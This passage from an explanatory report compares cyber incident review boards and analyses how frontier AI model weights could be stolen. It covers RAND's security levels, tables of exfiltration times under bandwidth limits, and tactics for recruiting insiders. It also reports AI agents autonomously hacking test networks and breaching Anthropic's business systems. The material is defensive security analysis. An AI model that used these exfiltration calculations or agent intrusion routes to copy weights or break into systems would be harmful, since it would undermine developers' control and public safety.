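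The review ran into trouble almost at once. CISA was helping the victims respond to the intrusions, and the companies feared that the agency would pass whatever it learned to the board. Greene, who was then both a senior CISA official and a board member, spent much of the following weeks assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that companies were more willing to share embarrassing details with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than with CISA. Their preference was not entirely logical, since the FBI and the NSA also had seats on the board, although only CISA ran it.

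Greene now thinks a board should not start work during an incident, because a review distracts the people trying to stop it. By that standard, the Salt Typhoon review began too early. But if the board had waited for the incident to end, it might never have started. In July 2025, ten months after the first news reports, Just Security's *What It Takes to Stop the Next Salt Typhoon* (2025) found no indication that the companies had fully dealt with the intrusion. Spies try to stay hidden for as long as they can, so waiting until an incident is over would suit reviews of plane crashes much better than reviews of espionage.

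The board did not get far enough to test any of this. In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, acting Secretary of Homeland Security Benjamine Huffman dismissed all its members in a memo. He cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The memo also dismissed the members of the department's other advisory committees.

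Troy Edgar, the department's nominee for deputy secretary, gave the Senate a different reason the following month. According to MeriTalk, he called the dismissals "a great idea" and said that CISA had overstepped its authority and that the board had been "going in the wrong direction". When Senator Andy Kim asked who was now investigating Salt Typhoon, Edgar said CISA was. He also promised the department would bring the board back "at the right time".

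Neither explanation is very convincing. The members were unpaid, so dismissing them cannot have saved much money, and Edgar did not say what the wrong direction was. But Huffman removed the members of every advisory committee at the same time, so he is less likely to have been punishing this board for its findings or protecting the phone companies. A single memo was enough to stop an investigation of one of the most serious intrusions in US history.

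Nothing has clearly replaced that investigation. The FCC said in March 2025 that its new national security council would look into Chinese hackers, but Just Security did not expect a public report. The FBI offered a $10 million reward for information about people linked to Salt Typhoon, which might help catch someone but would not explain how the companies' defences failed. Representative Mark Green suggested that a congressional committee might have to take over the board's work. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, repeatedly asked in public why the government did not know more about the campaign.

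### Attempts to bring it back

In late May 2025, four Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin, sent Noem a letter asking her to re-establish the board. They wrote that ending the Salt Typhoon review was depriving the public of a full account (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). They also wrongly listed SolarWinds among the incidents the board had investigated. Some members of Congress from the president's party had doubts about the board. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a leading House Republican on cyber policy had asked the department to review the board's activities.

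The board still seems to exist in law. Greene noted in September 2025 that the administration had kept the executive order behind it while repealing other cyber orders, but had appointed no new members. There was no sign by early December 2026 that this had changed.

Supporters have been trying to establish a board in law since before the dismissals. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security proposed a bill that would have made the board permanent, with its own funding, full-time staff and limited subpoena power. More than a year later the bill had no sponsor in Congress. Wheeler had urged senators to grant such powers even if the large technology companies lobbied hard against them.

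Interest in such a board revived in 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. In September, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the board would have subpoena power and technical staff. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board would investigate near misses as well as successful attacks, and it would not assign legal fault. These terms would fix many of the old board's weaknesses, but the bill mainly concerns attacks by AI agents, so it might not cover a theft by human hackers.

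Markey's bill had only Democratic backing when he introduced it. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on 18 November, reported a proposal with support from both parties. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

Congress has been cautious about the phone companies as well. In September 2026, nearly two years after Salt Typhoon came to light, Warner and the Republican senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill in response. The bill would set up a group from government and industry to write voluntary best practices (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). That group would have to work without the root-cause analysis that the board was supposed to provide.

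### Boards in Australia, the EU and the Netherlands

Australia established its Cyber Incident Review Board in law from the start, through the Cyber Security Act 2024. The responsible minister appoints the board's members. The minister, the government's cyber security coordinator, an affected organisation or a member of the board can refer an incident for review. The board can start only after the immediate response has ended and the minister has approved the terms of reference. Greene wants the first of these conditions for the United States. The chair first asks for information and can then require an organisation to produce documents, with a civil penalty for refusing. The board must not assign blame, and it publishes its final reports without the sensitive parts.

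An Australian minister who doesn't want a review can therefore prevent it, much as the US department avoided a review of SolarWinds. The Australian board's power to demand documents is stronger than any power the American board had, but narrower than the NTSB's, which also covers testimony.

The EU's mechanism depends even more on governments' consent. Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reviews a serious incident if the European Commission or a network of national crisis authorities asks it to and the countries concerned approve. ENISA cannot force a company to give evidence, and a public version of its report is optional. ENISA has a permanent staff, so it does not depend on volunteers, but a country embarrassed by an intrusion could refuse a review.

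The Dutch Safety Board is the most independent of the four. It has its own investigators, has operated since 2005, and can choose its cases and compel evidence. Because it investigates accidents and disasters of all kinds, it also has work between major cyber incidents. Greene saw the lack of such work as a real problem for the American board, since few organisations can keep a skilled team waiting for the next emergency. But a general safety board may know less about computer networks than a specialist one. In the DigiNotar case, the Dutch board left the technical investigation to Fox-IT.

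| | US Cyber Safety Review Board | Australian Cyber Incident Review Board | EU incident review mechanism | Dutch Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order, 2021 | Statute, 2024 | EU regulation, in force since 2025 | Statute; operating since 2005 |
| Power to compel | None | Documents, after a voluntary request | None | Can enter premises and demand information |
| Who picks cases | President or homeland security secretary | Several parties can refer; minister approves the terms | Commission or crisis network asks; countries concerned approve | The board itself |
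| Conflicts of interest | Members step aside if a review covers their employer or its competitors | Members disclose their interests | People whom ENISA consults disclose conflicts | Own investigators, with no seats reserved for industry |
| Publication | Unclassified version, after the president receives the report | Public report without sensitive material | Optional | Public reports |
| Reviews completed | Three; a fourth abandoned | Unclear | Unclear | Many, including DigiNotar and Citrix |

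### What candour and survival seem to depend on

The Microsoft report shows that a board can be candid without subpoenas, full-time members or a statute. But Microsoft chose to cooperate, and Smith has warned that other companies may be less willing, so the report doesn't show that boards can generally do without them. The inquiry into the US Office of Personnel Management better shows what compulsion adds, because the agency became much more forthcoming after a subpoena. Greene expects that a board with subpoena power would usually not need to use it, which is plausible, but no cyber board has yet had the power long enough to test this.

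Control over the choice of cases seems to matter most when the government itself may be at fault, because ministers who have that control can avoid embarrassing cases. The US department gave its board three subjects that were mainly failures outside the federal government, and withheld a case in which federal defences had failed badly. The Dutch board, which chose its own subject, criticised the people who ran public bodies. Singapore is a partial exception, since its government convened the SingHealth inquiry and the committee still blamed government-owned organisations. However, that case was too public to ignore, with the prime minister among the victims.

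A statute probably helps a board survive. The American board worked for about three years, while the NTSB has lasted since 1967 and the Dutch board since 2005. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a statute, because statutory boards that failed are easy to forget. Congress created the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, in 1990, but it did not begin operating until 1998. A fixed term also does not fully protect a board's members. In 2025 President Trump removed Alvin Brown from the NTSB before his term ended.

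The NTSB carried on without Brown because it had other members and a permanent staff. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no full-time staff of its own to finish the Salt Typhoon review once its members were gone. Funding and permanent investigators may therefore protect a board as much as its legal basis does. However, the boards that have lasted have all three, so their history doesn't show how much each one matters.

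There is even less evidence on whether industry members make a board more or less candid. The American Cyber Safety Review Board is the only one of the four that gave working executives a vote on a review of a major technology company, and the executives with the clearest conflicts took no part in that review. Herr told the Senate that aviation investigators argued for some fifty years over the size and independence of their board before it took its present form. The Cyber Safety Review Board stopped operating before it could try a second design.

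## Which findings apply to model weights

No board has investigated a theft of model weights, so applying the boards' findings to AI companies means relying partly on what security experts think such a theft would involve. RAND's 2024 study of weight security collected those opinions and covers bribery, burglary and other routes that hardly appear in the reviews of Microsoft, SingHealth, OPM and DigiNotar.

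### How RAND built its security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in national security, fourteen senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security) and two specialists in insider threat, the risk from people with legitimate access. It also drew on academic papers, company security reports and news coverage of past attacks.

RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" sorts attackers into five tiers by resources and skill, from amateurs to the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, and lists 38 ways to steal weights. It includes a route if the research found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to cases that had never become public. The routes range from unpatched software and guessed passwords to planted job candidates, armed break-ins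 and military takeover.

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each tier. A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. The experts judged eight of the 38 routes likely infeasible for the three lower tiers but feasible for at least one of the top two, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them.

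Finally, the researchers defined five security levels, one for each tier of attacker. They generally put each defence in the lowest level whose attackers could use the route it blocks. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-factor login, basic access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
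| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, restricted ways to use them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, a security team of about 100, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation or special hardware, eight independent layers |

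A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed. Under SL5, nobody works on the system alone, and several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network. The company builds its own hardware and software or gets them from exceptionally trusted suppliers. It also puts security ahead of keeping the service running, so engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a serious outage. Microsoft put keeping the service running ahead of security in 2021, when it stopped rotating its signing keys after an outage.

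RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

### What the estimates can and cannot show

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's levels are therefore least certain for theft by states.

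The feasibility scores also look more precise than they are. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, some gave ranges or general remarks instead of numbers, and the researchers combined these responses into what they called a "center of mass". The scores are for a company assumed to have basic defences, so they don't show how well a heavily defended one would fare. Nobody has measured how much the SL4 or SL5 measures would reduce the chance of theft.

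The study's main advantage over the boards' reviews is that it was not limited to intrusions that became public. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Their testimony partly corrects for the boards' unusual sample of cases, although outsiders can't check what they said about secret operations. The study is good evidence about which routes exist but doesn't reliably show how likely a theft is.

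In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among the top ten priorities for AI security. This technique keeps data inside a protected area of a chip while the chip works on it, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine should not be able to read it. RAND's experts had overwhelmingly backed it two years earlier, when the version for AI chips was not ready for everyday use. Its place on the 2026 list suggests that some of the hardest problems still needed a lot of work. But the two studies are not independent, since Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav helped write both.

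### AI is making attacks cheaper

Attackers have been short of skilled people. According to RAND, even the most advanced states seldom run their best-resourced operations, which need dedicated teams to tailor the attack to each target. AI could ease this shortage.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI, which had estimated that a human would need about 20 hours.

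Eight months later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

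The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit hacking, but this matters less for state theft because a government that held a model's weights could remove its safeguards. The lack of defenders is a more important limitation, since a frontier developer should have people watching for intruders at all hours.

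Tests on real software and hardware show large gains too, but also a ceiling. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated "Elite". (Irregular employs several of the people who wrote the July agenda.)

Attackers have started to use these abilities. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier its chief executive, Richard Horne, had blamed the growing danger on old vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming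 months*).

This makes it more urgent to fix known weaknesses. Leaving them unfixed was the only failing common to all four reviewed cases. A company might leave a weakness unfixed for years without an attacker exploiting it if searching for such weaknesses takes weeks of expert work, but that is less likely when a search costs $50.

AI probably helps weaker attackers more than the strongest states, because states already have expert teams and reuse tools they have paid for. A criminal group with a good model might now manage some of what RAND, in 2024, expected only from a state group. If so, SL3 defences would stop fewer criminals than their definition implies. States could still benefit by running more operations at once. AI agents are less help with bribing an engineer or getting past a guard, so these routes may become relatively more important at companies that fix their software quickly.

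Defenders can use AI too, and software makers have been releasing patches at record rates. But Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could.

### A signing key and a weight file

The one big advantage a company has when it protects weights instead of signing keys is that weights are much larger. A signing key takes up a few kilobytes at most, so an intruder can copy it almost instantly, and nobody watching the volume of outgoing data would notice. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte, hundreds of millions of times as much.

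In most other ways, weights are harder to protect. Microsoft could make its stolen key useless by revoking it, as it did eight days after the State Department's warning, or by rotating it on schedule. A developer has no similar way to disable a stolen copy of its weights. The hackers also had to present their forged tokens to Microsoft's systems, which gave Microsoft a chance to catch them each time. Someone who steals weights can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer's systems again.

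Stolen weights lose value as better models appear. AISI found that in 2025, models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking ability, and that the gap had narrowed by February 2026. A government that waited might therefore get similar abilities for free within a year. But AISI cautioned that this finding did not predict whether published models would match the more recent jumps in ability, and even a few months' head start could be valuable to a spy agency.

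Most of the eight mechanisms that the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended for login systems therefore have no equivalent for weights. The main exception is keeping the secret in isolated hardware. Companies can store a signing key in a device that signs data on request but never reveals the key. RAND proposed a similar device that would hold the weights, run the model and release only its answers. RAND's researchers thought this would be far more robust than their other options, but they knew of no existing version. A signing device does one small calculation at a time, whereas running a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange data. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed such a device as something to develop.

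Even a perfect device would not stop an intruder from misusing the model on the company's own systems. The DigiNotar intruder issued false certificates from inside that company's systems, and someone with the right access could similarly use an AI company's model without copying it.

### How fast the weights could leave

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it out would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. Limiting outgoing bandwidth therefore gives defenders more time to notice a theft.

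RAND suggested a much tighter limit for SL4, with hardware restricting all data leaving a protected site each year to a small share of the size of the weights, perhaps 5 percent. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second on average.

But a thief may not need the whole file. Models often work fairly well when each parameter is stored in only four bits, which would halve the size of this one. Many large models consist partly of separate "experts", only some of which are used for any given word. RAND warned that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. The table shows how these shortcuts would reduce the time needed.

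| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 50 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, one byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 20 years |
| All the weights, four bits each | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 10 years |
| A quarter of the weights, four bits each | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 2.5 years |

RAND recommended that companies set limits on outgoing data as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, which is slightly stricter than the last row. It also warned that these limits might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous.

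The experts disagreed about these limits more than about most other measures. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Disruption is a real concern because 50 gigabytes a year allows only about 400 tokens per second, at about four bytes of text per token. That is enough for a small group of users, but not for a popular chatbot. A company could run many separate sites, each with its own limit, but an intruder who got into twenty of them could take a different twentieth of the weights file from each.

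Researchers need exceptions too, and one of RAND's options at SL3 allows at most 50 accounts for approved researchers, each with one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to remove the 500-gigabyte version, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need ten months.

None of these limits stops someone from physically carrying out a copy. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so RAND's higher security levels require labs to ban phones and storage devices near the weights and physically disable USB ports.

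### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from the reviews | Does it apply to weights? |
|---|---|
| Rotate secrets, and revoke them after a theft | No |
| Keep the secret in isolated storage | Yes, with changes |
| Log access and keep the records | Yes, with changes |
| Give few people access | Yes |
| Check acquisitions and suppliers | Yes, with a wider range of suppliers |
| Hold leaders accountable for security | Yes, with different measures of success |
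| Put off new features until security improves | Yes, but the delay has to come earlier |
| Rely on customers to notice misuse | No |

**Isolated storage.** Hackers reached SingHealth's patient database partly because its IT company had kept an unneeded network connection open. The same mistake would be dangerous for model weights. But weights are harder to isolate than most secrets because a developer uses them constantly and in several places. RAND counted five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, public services, and computers run by another organisation. A company could isolate the research copy and still lose the weights through a less secure one. Isolation also hinders research, since popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights.

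**Access logs.** The board wanted cloud providers to log every use of a signing key and keep the logs for two years after the key expires. Weights never expire, so a developer has no obvious date for deleting the logs. Logging every use would also be less informative for weights, because servers read them constantly in normal operation. It is more useful to log new copies, changes to the software that handles the weights, and data leaving the site. At SL4, RAND wants hardware that prevents anyone from editing these logs, and an alert for any communication that doesn't match a short list of known behaviours.

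Someone also has to act on the alerts. The SingHealth committee's rule that staff should report even failed attacks applies unchanged to AI companies, and is arguably more important for them because they can't undo a successful attack.

**Narrow permissions.** At DigiNotar, one administrator account with a weak password could control every certificate server. RAND's Security Level 3 would let at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Making a full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought a reduction that sharp was unnecessary or impractical.

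The reviews offer little evidence about malicious employees, but RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Foreign agents can recruit an engineer without revealing that they work for a government. They can pretend to be someone else and appeal to a cause the engineer already supports, such as making AI companies more open or slowing down AI progress. Colleagues sometimes notice that something is wrong. RAND cites a Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest.

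Limits on how many people have access also don't cover AI agents. Martin reported that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. An agent with access to a developer's network could pose a similar risk to the weights. Gekker and colleagues ranked better controls on what agents may do third in importance, just ahead of confidential computing.

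**Acquisitions and suppliers.** Microsoft connected an acquired company's compromised laptop to its network, and the hackers who breached OPM used a contractor's login. AI companies should check for both problems, but they also depend on suppliers that are much harder to check. RAND thought popular machine learning software would probably fail a strict security review because it relies on so many other pieces of software. It described network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap in hardware checks, and doubted that standard cloud services could meet SL4. A developer that rents its computing power can't fix its cloud provider's security alone. RAND also wanted companies to vet their investors, who could use their influence to obtain access or weaken security.

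The Microsoft and OPM reviews both blamed leaders for giving security too little priority. For SL4, RAND recommends giving the security team a veto over product and network decisions, even commercially important ones. A veto is more concrete than the review board's advice that Microsoft's leaders should focus on culture, but it is still hard to enforce because a chief executive can overrule or replace the head of security.

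AI developers would also need a different way to judge their executives. A cloud provider's customers may complain or leave after a breach, but an AI developer might never learn that its weights had been stolen, and much of the harm could fall on people who have never used its products. A bonus for a year without known thefts would therefore reward luck or poor monitoring. A better measure would be how well the company does when skilled testers try to steal the weights.

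Microsoft could put off new features and move engineers from unrelated products to improve its login system. An AI company could do the same, but each new model may be a more attractive target than the last. The company would have to delay training, not just release, until its defences were ready, because the weights can be stolen during training. RAND warned that some SL5 measures could take years to put in place. Delaying training would hurt the company much more than putting off a feature, especially if competitors carried on.

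### A theft that no customer would notice

Microsoft learned from a customer that it had been breached, and OPM learned from a government response team. The theft of model weights might prompt no such warning, because a foreign government could run the model in its own data centre without the developer's customers seeing anything unusual.

Outsiders might still discover the theft, though probably too late to protect the weights. The thief could publish them, although a spy agency would have little reason to. The thief could also offer a service whose answers resembled the original model's, but so could a company that had only distilled the model. An intelligence agency might learn of the theft while spying on the thief. This is one reason to improve the sharing of secret intelligence with AI companies, which Gekker and colleagues also recommended.

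A developer therefore has to detect the theft itself, preferably before the copying finishes. RAND suggested placing fake weights on a server that no employee should touch, so that any attempt to open them would raise an alarm, although many experts doubted that such traps work. At SL4, RAND also recommended having staff and automated software regularly try to smuggle data out of the protected site, so that the company can find gaps before a real theft.

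The reviewed cases give a rough idea of how long defenders need to detect an intrusion. SingHealth's administrators spotted the copying a week after it began. The State Department noticed its intruder after a month, and OPM took eleven months to find the second of its two intruders. If a developer took as long as SingHealth, it would have to limit outgoing data to about 1.7 megabits per second to keep the 125-gigabyte partial copy from finishing before it was detected. The limit would be about 370 kilobits per second if it took as long as the State Department, and about 34 kilobits per second if it took as long as OPM.

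RAND's suggested SL4 limit of about 13 kilobits per second is stricter than all three, but it only delays theft. RAND also noted that most state-backed groups go undiscovered for years, and one that stayed hidden for two and a half years could still steal the partial copy.

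## What AI companies disclose and what outsiders have checked

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangers they test their models for and the protections they plan to use. The frameworks usually cover the theft of weights, but none of the four developers compared below claims that it can stop a determined state. Anthropic and xAI claim protection only against weaker attackers. Google DeepMind recommends security levels without saying which it has reached, and OpenAI does not specify which attackers it expects to stop. In 2026 outside researchers spent time inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were studying subjects other than weight security.

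### Which attackers the companies plan for

Anthropic has been the most specific. Its policy has tied protections to AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which rise as models become more dangerous. These are separate from RAND's levels, so ASL-3 does not mean SL3. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the ASL-3 security standard covered criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who target many organisations. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic in particular, and about ten other groups that have a state's resources or backing and can exploit flaws nobody else knows about.

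The same version narrowed the standard's coverage of employees. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic 2026, list of policy changes). From 14 May 2025 it excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all sophisticated insiders whether or not they worked for a state. Later that month Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic 2025, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*).

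Anthropic called the revision minor, but the timing looks bad because the company loosened a standard days before it began claiming to meet it. Anthropic may simply have been more honest in the new wording about what it could do. Still, one of the most likely ways for a foreign government to get the weights is through an engineer working on its behalf.

Anthropic had a reason for leaving out states. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the ETO AGORA database of AI governance documents, lists as one trigger for ASL-3 a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A state that can break into Anthropic probably doesn't need that help. That reasoning makes sense for weapons, but it doesn't cover other reasons a state might want the weights, such as catching up with American developers or running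 cyber operations that no company can observe. Models have become much better at hacking since 2025, so the exclusion matters more now.

In October 2024, Anthropic described the controls it planned for ASL-3, and several resemble RAND's recommendations:

- Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and would need a stated reason, a hardware login device and a colleague's approval.
- Researchers would have tools that let them work without touching the weights directly.
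- Fake weights would serve as traps for intruders.
- Specialists would regularly sweep offices for listening devices.
- Outside testers would simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers.

Anthropic called these plans non-binding and wrote that many of the measures were already in place, without saying which. When it activated ASL-3, it also announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. This is the right kind of measure because large files take longer to steal when transfers are slow, and the size of the weights is one of the few advantages a defender has. But Anthropic did not disclose the limits, so outsiders cannot work out whether stealing the weights would take hours or years.

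Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by May. The announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It cites RAND's view that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies. RAND reached that conclusion about SL5, its highest security level, and did not conclude that companies are helpless against every state operation. The citation therefore justifies missing SL5 better than it justifies missing SL4. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched research projects, which it had earlier described as a search for unconventional ways to reach much higher levels of security.

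Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security of roughly SL2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, roughly SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Of these three levels, only SL4 is meant to stop even the standard operations of leading state groups. A developer could therefore follow Google's recommendation and protect a dangerously good hacking model at a level meant to stop only opportunistic professionals. Because the framework sets targets, readers can't use it to judge how secure Google's weights are today.

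xAI, the developer of Grok, wrote in its August 2025 risk management framework that its security was sufficient to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor". That is a clear claim about what it has already achieved, and it leaves out states altogether.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lists security controls such as restricted access, monitoring and independent security audits. It does not distinguish the attackers these controls should stop from those they might not. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some sensitive technology onto offline systems, added biometric checks at its offices and blocked internet connections that staff had not specifically approved. These measures would hinder both states and criminals, but OpenAI has not said by how much.

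| Developer | Framework | Attackers covered | Targeted attacks by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 standard, May 2025; policy rewritten in 2026 | Criminals, corporate spies, less sophisticated insiders, untargeted state campaigns | Excluded from ASL-3 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Depends on the model: roughly SL2 to SL4 | Covered only at SL4, as a target |
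| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI | Risk management framework, August 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | Outside the claim |

Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, because hackers can read whatever they publish. That doesn't justify being vague about which attackers they expect to stop. A state group that wants the weights will try to steal them regardless of what a company's framework contains, and it would learn little about how to get in from the company's admission that the group might succeed. Customers, governments and investors would learn more from that admission.

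### The public record on weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) says there were no known, publicly confirmed thefts of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light in the year since.

The leaks that RAND counted happened after developers had given copies of their weights to outsiders. Meta gave its 2023 language model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put a copy on a public file-sharing network. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. These leaks show that weights can escape through anyone who is given a copy, however good the developer's own defences are, but they are not evidence that anyone broke into a developer's systems.

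The absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose there was an even chance that a state had stolen a frontier model, and only one such theft in ten would have become public by now. The absence of any report should then lower the estimated chance of a theft from 50 to 47 percent. If half of such thefts would have become public, it should fall to 33 percent. These figures are invented, but one in ten seems closer to the truth than half, because a spy agency has no reason to announce a theft and RAND's experts knew of many state attacks that had stayed secret.

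### Four incidents that stopped short of the weights

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023 while secretly working with technology companies in China. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from company files into a notes application on a work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account.

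None of the official reviews found a malicious employee, but Ding, an engineer at a frontier developer, did steal AI secrets. The espionage verdicts mean the jury concluded that he at least knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government. By the indictment's dates, Google discovered the uploads about nineteen months after they began, longer than the US Office of Personnel Management took to find its second intruder. A developer that took that long to notice someone copying weights would have to limit outgoing data to about 20 kilobits per second to keep the 125-gigabyte partial copy from getting out first.

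Ding's success shows that an insider could get useful secrets out of Google in 2022, but not that the same person could have taken a model. The two thousand pages he uploaded take up thousands of times less space than a terabyte of weights, so their size would not have stood out. Many engineers also need chip documents for their work, whereas few need to copy a model.

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker had taken details about the design of OpenAI's products but had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and directors in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had stolen no customer data, and they believed the hacker was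 a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but outsiders cannot tell, because it made that judgement without the FBI, which is better placed to recognise a foreign intelligence operation. Even if the weights were safe, stolen design details could help someone who later obtained the weights. The incident is most useful as evidence about disclosure. The public learned of the breach from a newspaper fifteen months later, and the same could happen after a theft of weights.

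In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents reportedly got in through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*) and reached sales, human resources and IT systems (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic's Business Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The data reportedly included meeting notes, pay and job offers, and internal Slack messages (AiSeek, 2026, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*).

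Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards, Abdullahi reported. According to AiSeek, Anthropic also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day.

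A well-defended developer should keep its sales records and its weights on separate systems, so that breaking into one need not help an intruder reach the other. If Anthropic is right about what Cathedral reached, the separation held, although Cathedral may not have tried to go further. The intrusion is still worrying because pay records and private messages would help a foreign agency work out which engineers have access to the weights, and which might be unhappy or short of money. In the Microsoft case, too, the hackers entered the corporate network long before they read anyone's email. Anthropic detected "some of the activity" early, which is a good sign, but it is unclear how much it missed, and a state group would not have reported its intrusion afterwards.

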